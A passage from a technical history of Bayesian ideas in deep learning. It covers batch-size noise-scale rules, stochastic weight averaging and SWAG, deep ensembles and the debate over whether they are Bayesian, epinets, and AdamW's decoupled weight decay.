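Smith and Le tested the predictions on MNIST with a network of 800 hidden units. In the basic experiment they trained it on 1,000 images, with a learning rate of 1 and momentum of 0.9. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the network couldn't train with batches smaller than about 10. When they varied the learning rate, the best batch size grew in proportion to it over two orders of magnitude. The best batch size was also proportional to the number of training images once there were more than about 20,000, and the results fitted the predicted momentum rule well.

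The predictions for dataset size and momentum appear to have been new, and they held on this network. But the networks in these experiments had no weight decay and therefore no proper prior, so the Bayesian evidence that was supposed to explain the results was undefined. When Smith and Le added weight decay, the gap between small and large batches shrank a lot, which surprised them. This makes sense if batch noise was substituting for ordinary regularisation.

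### Increasing the batch instead of reducing the rate

Practitioners usually reduce the learning rate in stages during training. In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017), the noise scale suggested an alternative. Take a dataset of $n=50{,}000$ images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 128. Ignoring momentum,

$$g\approx\frac{0.1\times50{,}000}{128}\approx39.$$

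Dividing the learning rate by 5 gives a noise scale of $0.02\times50{,}000/128\approx7.8$. Keeping the rate at 0.1 and multiplying the batch size by 5, to 640, gives the same value, $0.1\times50{,}000/640\approx7.8$. If training depends on the learning rate and batch size only through the noise scale, the two changes should have the same effect. With the larger batch, each pass through the dataset takes a fifth as many updates.

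Smith and colleagues tested this by training a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with three schedules. One reduced the learning rate, one increased the batch size and one combined the two. All three produced almost identical training curves when plotted against the number of passes through the data. They then started with a higher learning rate and a correspondingly larger batch size.

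| Schedule | Updates | Test accuracy | Median of five more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate falls from 0.1, batch stays at 128 | about 80,000 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Rate stays at 0.1, batch grows from 128 | about 29,000 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Rate starts at 0.5, batch grows from 640 | under 6,500 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Same, with momentum 0.98 and batch growing from 3,200 | under 2,500 | 93.3% | 93.5% |

By the formula, all four schedules start from the same noise scale. The first three reached about the same accuracy, but the fourth was about one percentage point lower. Smith and colleagues attributed this to the slow build-up of momentum at the start of training, which the formula leaves out. They also capped the batch size at 5,120 and reduced the learning rate once it reached that size.

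On ImageNet, increasing the batch size from 8,192 to 81,920 partway through training cut the number of updates from just over 14,000 to under 6,000. Two runs that lowered the learning rate instead reached accuracies of 78.7% and 77.8%, while two that increased the batch size reached 78.1% and 76.8%. With higher momentum, training reached about 77% in under 2,500 updates.

Every schedule made the same number of passes through the data, so making fewer updates did not reduce the total computation. It can save time, however, because many processors can share a large batch. Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 76.1% accuracy in under 45 minutes with a constant batch size. Doubling the batch size after the first third of training cut the time to under 30 minutes at the same accuracy, but required twice as many processors from then on.

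### What the posterior contributed

This was a derived technique that worked, but most of the derivation is not Bayesian. The rule that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch predates both papers. Alex Krizhevsky used it in 2014, and Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, used it to train ResNet-50 in an hour with batches of 8,192 images. They justified it with an informal argument that doesn't involve noise. If the gradient barely changes over $k$ small steps at rate $\eta$, those steps add up to $k\eta$ times the average gradient, so a single step on the $k$ batches combined should use a rate of $k\eta$. By the same argument, the rule should fail when the gradient changes quickly. This happens early in training, so Goyal and colleagues started with a low rate and raised it over the first five passes through the data. Beyond about 8,000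 images per batch, accuracy fell rapidly.

Increasing the batch size during training also had precedents. Smith and colleagues cite proposals from 2012 onwards, and say their own contribution was to show that increasing the batch size is quantitatively equivalent to reducing the learning rate. The equivalence follows from a stochastic differential equation for SGD, which requires neither a prior nor a posterior.

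The rule that batch size should grow in proportion to dataset size is the best test of the Bayesian part of the theory. In the calculation for a single weight, the variance of the settled weight was $\eta c/(2hB)$, which doesn't depend on $n$, so keeping SGD behaving as before would not require changing the batch size when the dataset doubles. The factor of $n$ appears when one compares the noise to the loss summed over all examples, which sharpens as data accumulate, just as a posterior does. People without the Bayesian view might have guessed that larger datasets need less noise, because they need less regularisation, but not that the batch should grow in exact proportion.

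### What larger experiments found

For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), Shallue, Lee and colleagues trained 168,160 models on images and text. They tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for every batch size, instead of setting them by a rule, and counted the steps needed to reach a target error on held-out data.

The best learning rate tended to rise with the batch size, but it didn't consistently follow a linear or square-root rule, and in some cases it fell. Dataset size had no consistent effect on the largest batch size that still saved training steps. On MNIST, which Smith and Le used in their experiments, the effect was tiny or absent. These results limit the usefulness of Smith and Le's rule, since practitioners can change the learning rate as well as the batch size. They don't directly refute Smith and Le, who looked for the batch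 size with the highest accuracy at a fixed learning rate.

Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence that large batches necessarily make the final model worse. They attributed much of the earlier disagreement to differences in how researchers had tuned the learning rate and how long they had trained. When large batches did cause overfitting on ImageNet, label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels, reduced the error by up to one percentage point. They had first tried adding Gaussian noise to the gradients, which didn't help. If the only problem were that large batches reduce gradient noise, adding noise should have helped, though the added noise lacks the uneven shape of batch noise.

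In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed the batch noise by computing every gradient on all of CIFAR-10, which makes $B=n$ and the noise scale zero. They still reached an accuracy of over 95%, comparable to ordinary SGD, though they needed a carefully adjusted training procedure and an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient. Good generalisation therefore doesn't depend on batch noise, although the noise may still be a convenient regulariser.

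Later work also challenged the linear rule for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Smith and colleagues had reported that the three schedules closely tracked each other when they used Adam on CIFAR-10. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, observed that the accuracies in the same graph diverged before the last drop in the learning rate, and derived a square-root rule for Adam from the curvature of the loss. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived a square-root rule for Adam and the related optimiser RMSprop from stochastic differential equations, and confirmed it in experiments on images and language.

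The square root arises because Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size. If noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the batch size, so the effective learning rate is proportional to $\eta\sqrt B$, where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate. The noise scale depends on the effective rate divided by $B$, which is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt B$. Keeping it constant means doubling $\eta$ when the batch size grows fourfold.

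*Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a consistent rule heuristically. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that deriving such rules from the equation alone can mislead. An earlier rule for RMSprop left the equation unchanged but altered its starting conditions, which changed the behaviour the rule was meant to preserve. The 2024 paper recommends preserving something practitioners care about, such as the final loss.

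### Batch sizes for language models

Developers of language models now mostly ask about the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save fewer and fewer training steps. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed estimating it as the variance of the gradient divided by the gradient's squared length. They also called this quantity a noise scale, but it measures how well a batch estimates the gradient and is unrelated to a posterior.

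In 2025 Shane Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size for language models grows with the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. This resembles Smith and Le's rule, but the growth is slower than proportional. The finding also concerns the speed of training on text that the model usually sees only once, whereas Smith and Le's rule concerns the choice among minima that fit a fixed dataset.

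The practice of increasing the batch size during training has lasted better than the theory behind it. The Llama 3 developers increased the batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens during pretraining in 2024, citing stability and efficiency. William Merrill and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly and found that it rises early in training. When they increased the batch size to match, a model with 1 billion weights reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

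In Seesaw, a schedule for Adam, Alexandru Meterez and colleagues (2025) revived the idea of trading a lower learning rate for a larger batch. Where a standard schedule would halve the rate, Seesaw divides it by $\sqrt2$ and doubles the batch, which has the same effect on $\eta/\sqrt B$. On models with up to 600 million weights, it matched the loss of the standard schedule with the same computation and about 36% less running time. They justified it with an analysis of noisy linear regression that used no prior.

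### Averaging the weights

Another way to deal with noise is to let the weights fluctuate and average their values. David Ruppert proposed this in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that, for convex problems, no other method based on noisy gradients converges faster. Neither result is Bayesian, but Mandt and colleagues later found a Bayesian use for averaging. If their four assumptions hold, the model is correct and the dataset is large, the average over a single pass through the data is approximately one sample from the posterior.

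*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) brought weight averaging back to deep networks as stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA trains a network as usual for most of the run, then holds the learning rate constant or cycles it up and down. The final network uses the plain average of the weights saved during this second phase.

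On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same amount of training. On ImageNet, ten extra passes with SWA raised ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97%. In a CIFAR-100 run from scratch at a constant learning rate, the network's accuracy stayed at about 65%, but averaging its weights from different points in the run produced a network with 81.7% accuracy.

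According to the paper, SWA "was inspired by following the trajectories" of Fast Geometric Ensembling, a method that several of the same researchers had published earlier that year. Fast Geometric Ensembling collects networks along a single training run and averages their predictions. Plots of the loss showed these networks around the edge of a low-loss region, so it was natural to try averaging their weights to reach the middle.

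Izmailov and colleagues used the stationary distribution to explain why the networks lie at the edge. In a space with a million dimensions, nearly every draw from a standard Gaussian is about 1,000 units from the centre, while the average of 25 independent draws is only about 200 units away. The Bayesian account therefore helped explain the method, and it may have encouraged the work, since co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson later argued for Bayesian deep learning. But the part they borrowed describes how SGD moves, and it would be just as useful if the Gaussian did not resemble a posterior.

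The sampling account also fails to explain why SWA improved test error. If SGD samples from a Gaussian centred on the minimum of the training loss, then averaging its iterates should approach that minimum and give a lower training loss than ordinary SGD. SWA often had a slightly higher training loss, yet its test error was clearly lower. Izmailov and colleagues attributed this to an asymmetry in the loss, which rises steeply on one side of the ordinary SGD solution. At a point further from the steep side, the test loss increases less if it is slightly shifted from the training loss. The fourth assumption, that the loss is quadratic around its minimum, rules out this asymmetry.

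The Bayesian account did lead to a follow-up, SWAG (SWA-Gaussian), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues, again including Wilson, proposed in 2019. SWAG centres a Gaussian on the SWA average and estimates its spread from the weights that SGD visits. It then draws perhaps 30 networks from the Gaussian and averages their predictions. This treats the path of SGD as information about the posterior, as Mandt and colleagues had suggested. SWAG gave better uncertainty estimates than several alternatives, including MC dropout. It became a common baseline in research on uncertainty, and Wilson and Izmailov later combined several copies of it as MultiSWAG. It did not become a standard part of training, and each prediction requires many passes through the network.

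Plain averaging spread much further. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, before SWA, averaged the last 5 or 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Llama 3 developers averaged checkpoints from the final phase of pretraining for the released model, and their report cites Polyak for the method. In 2025 researchers at ByteDance found that averaging checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate improves a language model, and that the averaged model's performance predicts fairly well how the model would perform if they reduced the rate. They use this to judge a training run without finishing it.

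## 2016 to 2021: deep ensembles, first non-Bayesian, then Bayesian

Weight averaging produces a single network, whereas the older practice of ensembling trains several networks separately and averages their predictions, as MacKay did for his winning competition entry in 1993. Researchers used ensembles mainly to improve accuracy until Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using them to estimate uncertainty.

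In 2016, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which they considered harder to implement and slower to train. The Bayesian interpretation of dropout influenced them only because they doubted it. They argued that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, and that users often set the dropout rate without looking at it. They found it more plausible that MC dropout works because it averages many networks, so they tried averaging networks that share no weights.

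### The recipe

A deep ensemble consists of about five copies of a network, each trained on the whole dataset from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order. Its prediction is the unweighted average of the copies' predictions.

For regression, each network outputs a variance as well as a mean, so its noise estimate can vary with the input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own random resample of the data, a standard way to make ensemble members differ, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting weights already provided enough variety.

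An ensemble of five networks had a better average log probability than MC dropout on eight of the ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used. Its squared error was often higher, for example 1.58 against 1.11 on the yacht data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the MC dropout networks used one noise level for all inputs. Only the number of networks changes in the ImageNet results, so they do isolate it.

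| Networks in the ensemble | Error | Average negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. MC dropout still labelled some letters as digits with near certainty, while the ensemble's uncertainty about the letters grew quickly as the researchers added networks.

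### Tests on shifted data

A larger comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), made ensembles the standard against which other methods were judged. They tested several methods on data increasingly unlike the training data. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images distorted in 16 ways at five levels of severity, as well as newsgroup posts and ad-click records.

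Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew, but ensembles of ten networks performed best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Tuning a single network's temperature on validation data, as Melis and colleagues had done, worked well on ordinary test images but much less well on distorted ones. Variational inference did best on shifted MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet or with LSTMs.

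An ensemble has more weights than one network, which might explain its advantage. In a test of this explanation, doubling the number of filters in single networks did not make them more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong shifts.

### Different starts, different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, suspected the reason was that networks from different random starts learn different functions, while the usual Bayesian approximations sample variations on one function. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much five networks from each source disagreed on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The measure is zero when all five make identical predictions.

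| Where the five networks come from | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian around one solution, with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one solution, with independent weights | 0.034 |

Noise can always increase disagreement, but it lowers accuracy, so the researchers plotted the two against each other. Separately trained networks had the better combination, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

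### Ensembles as numerical integration

Wilson had already described deep ensembles as Bayesian in 2019. Wilson and Izmailov made the full argument in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They argued that Bayesian inference aims to compute the posterior predictive, and that 10 or 100 networks best approximate its integral when they fit the data well and make different predictions. Further samples near a known solution add little.

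Suppose the posterior has three regions, containing 50%, 30% and 20% of the probability, and that networks in these regions give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being a cat. The exact posterior predictive probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. Averaging the predictions of a thousand samples from the largest region gives 0.9. Averaging those of three training runs, one ending in each region, gives about 0.53, which is closer to the exact value.

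Wilson and Izmailov checked this on a small regression problem for which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could compute the answer almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to this answer, and got closer as they added members. Variational inference greatly underestimated the uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

### MultiSWAG

If ensembles work by covering several regions, sampling within each region should help further. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG does this by building on SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of SGD around one solution. MultiSWAG runs SWAG from several random starts, draws 20 networks from each Gaussian and averages all their predictions. Training takes as long as it does for an ordinary ensemble with the same number of runs, but each prediction takes 20 times as many forward passes.

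On blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG gave better probabilities than deep ensembles, especially when the corruption was severe or there were few training runs. A variant called MultiSWA keeps only the centre of each Gaussian, so it makes predictions as fast as a deep ensemble. It did better than deep ensembles but worse than MultiSWAG. Part of the gain therefore came from weight averaging, which doesn't require a posterior, and part from sampling.

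The Bayesian reading also led to a prediction about model size. In ordinary training, test error can fall as networks grow, rise around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Wilson and Izmailov expected this pattern to disappear under proper Bayesian averaging, since a Bayesian with a reasonable prior should gain from a more flexible model. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100, both with the true labels and with 20% of them shuffled. As width increased, the error had a clear bump with SGD and a smaller one with SWAG, while with MultiSWAG it fell steadily.

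The prediction held, but the Bayesian account isn't the only one that could explain the result. In 2019, Mario Geiger and colleagues had argued, without using a posterior, that larger networks do better mainly because they vary less from one random start to another, and that averaging several networks of moderate size removes the same variation. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that carefully tuned weight decay can also reduce double descent.

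In a later blog post, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021), Wilson and Izmailov say that the Bayesian view of ensembles directly inspired MultiSWAG, and there is no reason to doubt it. But that view wasn't the only route to the idea. Two months before MultiSWAG, Fort and colleagues had combined separate starts with sampling around each solution. They found that the benefits add up, and said they did not intend to propose a new method. Even they had started from a question about posteriors, because they wanted to know why Bayesian methods that cover a single peak perform worse than ensembles.

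Some scientists used MultiSWAG. Miles Cranmer and colleagues, for example, used it in 2021 to predict when tightly packed planetary systems become unstable. Most people who wanted an ensemble kept using the original deep ensemble method, which requires no new code.

### Fixed random networks

Osband and colleagues had changed ensembles for Bayesian reasons in 2018, in the paper that also criticised dropout. They were concerned about agents that have never received a reward. In such an agent, every member of an ordinary ensemble learns to predict zero, possibly even for actions the agent has never tried, so the members agree and the agent stops exploring.

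Their remedy, randomised prior functions, adds a second network to each member:

$$f_m(x)=g_{w_m}(x)+\beta\,p_m(x).$$

Here $p_m$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $\beta$ scales its output. Training adjusts only $g$. Near the training data, $g$ learns to cancel $p_m$, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, so the predictions differ, much as draws from a prior would. For a linear model with Gaussian noise added to the training targets and suitable weight decay, each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior.

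Osband and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of $N$ columns where the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at each of $N$ steps, and each of these moves carries a small penalty. Random actions succeed about once in $2^N$ attempts, or once in a million for $N=20$. Agents with the fixed random networks succeeded on large grids, while ensembles without them did not. This is one of the clearer cases of a Bayesian argument producing a design, because someone who wanted only accuracy would have had no reason to add an untrained network to a trained one.

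In 2021, Osband and a partly different group proposed epinets to get the same effect with less computation. An epinet is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and a random vector $z$ as inputs, and adds a correction to the large network's output. Each value of $z$ acts like a different ensemble member, and part of the epinet is again random and fixed.

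Osband and colleagues judged epinets on joint predictions, meaning predictions for several inputs at once. For example, a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. Only joint predictions show whether more data would remove the uncertainty, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to explore. By this measure, a network with an epinet outperformed ensembles of hundreds of networks with far less computation. The designers did not require an epinet to approximate any posterior.

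Both methods have been adopted mostly in research on exploration. In 2024 Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind used epinets to decide which pairs of a language model's answers to show to human raters, and needed far fewer ratings to reach the same quality.

### Pushing the members apart

Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin proposed repulsive ensembles in 2021. Nothing in the original recipe stops two members from learning the same function, and then the second adds nothing. Their method trains the members together and changes each update to

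$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\left[\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_jk(w_i,w_j)}\right],$$

where $k$ is large when two members are close. The first term moves a member towards the nearest peak of the posterior, and the second pushes it away from the others. As Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, the rule comes from a gradient flow, a continuous form of gradient descent that here moves a whole distribution instead of one set of weights. With enough members, the distribution approaches the posterior.

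Very different weights can compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried pushing the members' predictions apart. On image benchmarks, the method was about as accurate as ordinary ensembles and mainly helped detect unfamiliar images. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble can train on separate machines without communicating, but this method loses that advantage. Few people use it outside research.

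*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) derives a much simpler change, a correction that users can apply to an ordinary ensemble after training to increase its estimated uncertainty.

### How far an ensemble is from the posterior

Wild and colleagues worked out what an ordinary ensemble converges to as the number of members grows. Each member ends at the minimum below its starting point, so the ensemble weights a solution by the chance that a random start leads there. The posterior instead weights it by how well it fits and how much volume it occupies. In the example with three regions, if random starts reach each region equally often, a growing ensemble converges to 0.53 rather than the posterior's 0.65. The ensemble and the posterior agree only if the chances of reaching the regions match their posterior probabilities and each region is very narrow.

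Wilson and Izmailov had replied to this kind of objection in a blog post, where they answer nine claims that ensembles are not Bayesian. They defend equal weights by saying that separate solutions have similar losses and surroundings, so their posterior probabilities should be similar. That is hard to believe in a space with millions of dimensions. If one region is 1% wider than another in 10,000 directions, its volume is $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as large. Smith and Le's explanation of why SGD generalises also depended on some minima having much more volume than others.

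Their stronger, more general reply is that every practical method for deep networks only approximates the posterior, so it makes no sense to call some Bayesian and others not. Like deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation doesn't converge to the posterior however many samples one draws, yet nobody calls it non-Bayesian. They propose ranking methods by how close their predictions come to the exact posterior predictive, and cite comparisons in which ensembles came closer to HMC than variational inference did.

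### What the label predicts

Under this proposal, how Bayesian a method is can be measured, so a claim that a method is highly Bayesian could turn out false. The proposal also separates how Bayesian a method is from how well it predicts. An ensemble may be close to the posterior predictive and predict well without the first causing the second. Wilson and Izmailov concede in the same post that ensembles can do better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test data differ from the training data, which is the setting where ensembles had become known for performing well.

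Under looser definitions, the term "Bayesian" means very little. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data and can take any form. The evidence is then highest for a prior that puts all its probability on weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. These settings all fit the data equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is one such distribution.

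The proof also applies to a single network that maximises the likelihood, so this sense of "Bayesian" can't explain why five networks do better than one. MacKay's version of the procedure was substantive because he let the data choose only the width of the prior, and the Occam factor then penalised priors that were too vague. That penalty disappears when the prior is unrestricted. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues offer no new method and say that their only goal is to establish the connection. Judged by whether it has led to new techniques or predictions, their result is so far a restatement.

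Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had distinguished ensembles, which combine models, from Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one model is right and hedges until there is enough data to tell which. Wilson and Izmailov replied with a testable prediction: the members of a deep ensemble all have the same architecture, so they should come to agree as data accumulate, just as a posterior narrows. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five and ten networks on growing portions of CIFAR-10 and found that disagreement falls roughly as a power of the number of examples. But they found similar power laws for MC dropout at a fixed dropout rate, and almost any account of learning implies that networks agree more when trained on more data.

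In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Taiga Abe and colleagues questioned whether an ensemble's diversity matters at all. They compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy. The single networks estimated uncertainty about as well and performed about as well on shifted data. The inputs on which ensemble members disagreed were largely the ones on which a larger network also improved. This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' results for wider networks, but those networks had not become more accurate on strongly shifted images. Abe and colleagues claim that an ensemble's performance on shifted data follows from its accuracy on ordinary data, however one obtains that accuracy. If so, averaging over several explanations of the data is a good way to improve a network but has no special role in estimating uncertainty.

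### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Deep ensembles remain a standard baseline, and people still use them when they have enough compute to train a network several times. Google DeepMind's 2025 weather model FGN, for instance, combines several separately trained networks. Researchers who want samples from the posterior now often start one sampling run from each member of an ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer report a test of this method on a vision transformer with 22 million weights. Sampling and a plain ensemble both reached 77% accuracy, but sampling improved the average log probability from −0.99 to −0.77.

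The usual measure of disagreement in an ensemble is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36. If both give 0.5, it is zero, because the predictions are identical, though each is uncertain. In 2024 Andreas Kirsch found a problem in large models, where this number shrinks towards zero as the networks get wider, even on unfamiliar inputs. His explanation is that a large network already behaves like an average over many smaller networks inside it, and such averages resemble each other.

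A Bayesian would more naturally expect disagreement to rise with network size, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Rosso and colleagues saw this in residual networks trained by a variational method, but disagreement fell with size in vision transformers sampled with dropout.

For large language models, the original recipe is too expensive because it would take about five pretraining runs. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times is affordable, but the copies tend to stay similar. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues showed this in 2023 for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as one would expect from Fort and colleagues' results. Approximating the posterior over the fine-tuned weights alone has a similar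 limitation. When Rosso and colleagues did this for Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the estimated uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used.

Most methods for language models therefore work with a single set of weights. Users look at the probabilities the model gives to its words, ask it to state its confidence, or sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Gal and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, refines the last approach. It groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Although Gal had done more than anyone to popularise the Bayesian reading of dropout, this method uses no distribution over weights. Semantic entropy catches answers the model makes up differently each time, but not a mistake the model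 has learned and repeats.

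## From 2017: weight decay and optimisers after the prior account

Under plain gradient descent, adding a Gaussian prior's penalty to the loss has the same effect as shrinking the weights directly. The two differ under Adam, which many researchers were using by 2017. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that shrinking the weights directly works better with Adam. Their version of Adam, AdamW, became the standard optimiser for large language models.

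### Two ways to apply decay under Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients and another, $\hat v$, of their squares. It divides $\hat m$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones.

Suppose we add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ to the average loss. In this notation, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s$ gives $\lambda=1/(s^2n)$. The penalty's gradient, $\lambda w$, joins the gradient $g$ of the data loss, and Adam computes both averages from the sum:

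$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m(g+\lambda w)}{\sqrt{\hat v(g+\lambda w)}+\epsilon}.$$

AdamW keeps the decay out of both averages and applies it as a separate term:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m(g)}{\sqrt{\hat v(g)}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda w.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

When an L2 penalty is added to the loss, Adam divides the resulting weight decay by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, along with the rest of the gradient. If one weight has typical gradients of 0.01 and another has typical gradients of 1, and the penalty's gradient is small compared with both, the penalty shrinks the first weight 100 times as fast as the second, relative to its size. AdamW shrinks both at the same relative rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty coefficient makes the two kinds of decay equivalent unless the optimiser scales all gradients equally.

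The MAP reading favours the first update because, ignoring noise, that update stops where $g+\lambda w=0$, the condition for a peak of the posterior. If we treat $\hat v$ as fixed, AdamW stops where $g+\lambda\sqrt{\hat v}\,w=0$, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a different width for each weight, narrower where the gradients are larger. But these widths depend on the data and change throughout training, whereas we choose a prior before seeing the data.

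Loshchilov and Hutter compared the updates by training a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Adam's best results were about as good without the penalty as with it. AdamW reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It often reached a lower training loss too, but it still generalised better when they compared runs with similar training losses. Its best decay strength also depended less on the learning rate, which made tuning easier. A group that classified brain signals gave them a comparison in which AdamW raised one network's accuracy from 61.3% to 72.0% and another's from 71.4% to 73.7%.

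Loshchilov and Hutter designed AdamW without using Bayes' rule. They wanted Adam to match SGD on image classification, and they went back to Hanson and Pratt's 1988 definition of weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a constant at each step. Popular software had implemented an L2 penalty instead and called it weight decay. The prior account encourages people to treat the two as the same, and this habit had helped to hide the fact that they differ under Adam.

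### Decay as drift

Soon after the first AdamW preprint, Aitchison (2018) gave a Bayesian account of the method in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, deriving an optimiser that uses direct decay instead of the penalty. After Aitchison pointed this out, Loshchilov and Hutter added a section on the theory to a later version of their paper, giving Aitchison full credit.

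Bayesian filtering estimates a quantity that changes over time from a series of noisy observations. Here the quantity is the best value of a single weight, given the current values of all the others. Training keeps changing the other weights, so this best value $w^*$ keeps moving. Nobody can track all the dependencies in a large network, so Aitchison treats the movement as random drift:

$$w^*_{t+1}=(1-\rho)\,w^*_t+\text{noise of variance }\eta^2.$$

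The factor $1-\rho$ keeps the value from drifting arbitrarily far from zero. The observations are the gradients, which indicate the direction of the best value. At each step, the filter first multiplies its estimate by $1-\rho$ to allow for the drift, then moves it by the gradient times the estimate's current variance $\sigma^2$. The decay happens in the multiplication, before the gradient update, so $\sigma^2$ doesn't scale it. This is AdamW's separate weight decay term, with $\rho$ in place of $\eta\lambda$.

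The same assumption explains Adam's square root. A gradient $g$ carries information that reduces the variance by about $\sigma^4g^2$, and the drift adds $\eta^2$ back. The two balance when

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}},$$

where $\langle g^2\rangle$ is the average squared gradient. This is the step size in Adam. Earlier Bayesian derivations divided by $\langle g^2\rangle$ itself, and Khan and Rue needed an extra approximation to get the root. When the gradients carry little information, $\sigma^2$ settles at a constant instead and the filter behaves like SGD.

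Aitchison turned the filter into a new optimiser, AdaBayes, which moves between these two regimes automatically. The table gives test errors in percent for two image classifiers.

| Network and data | SGD | Adam | AdamW | AdaBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.17 | 7.11 | 5.08 | 4.84 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.58 | 6.69 | 5.19 | 4.56 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 22.71 | 27.59 | 24.85 | 22.92 |
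| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 21.29 | 26.64 | 23.48 | 22.09 |

AdaBayes beat AdamW in all four cases but lost to SGD on CIFAR-100. Aitchison concluded only that AdaBayes performed comparably to the best adaptive methods.

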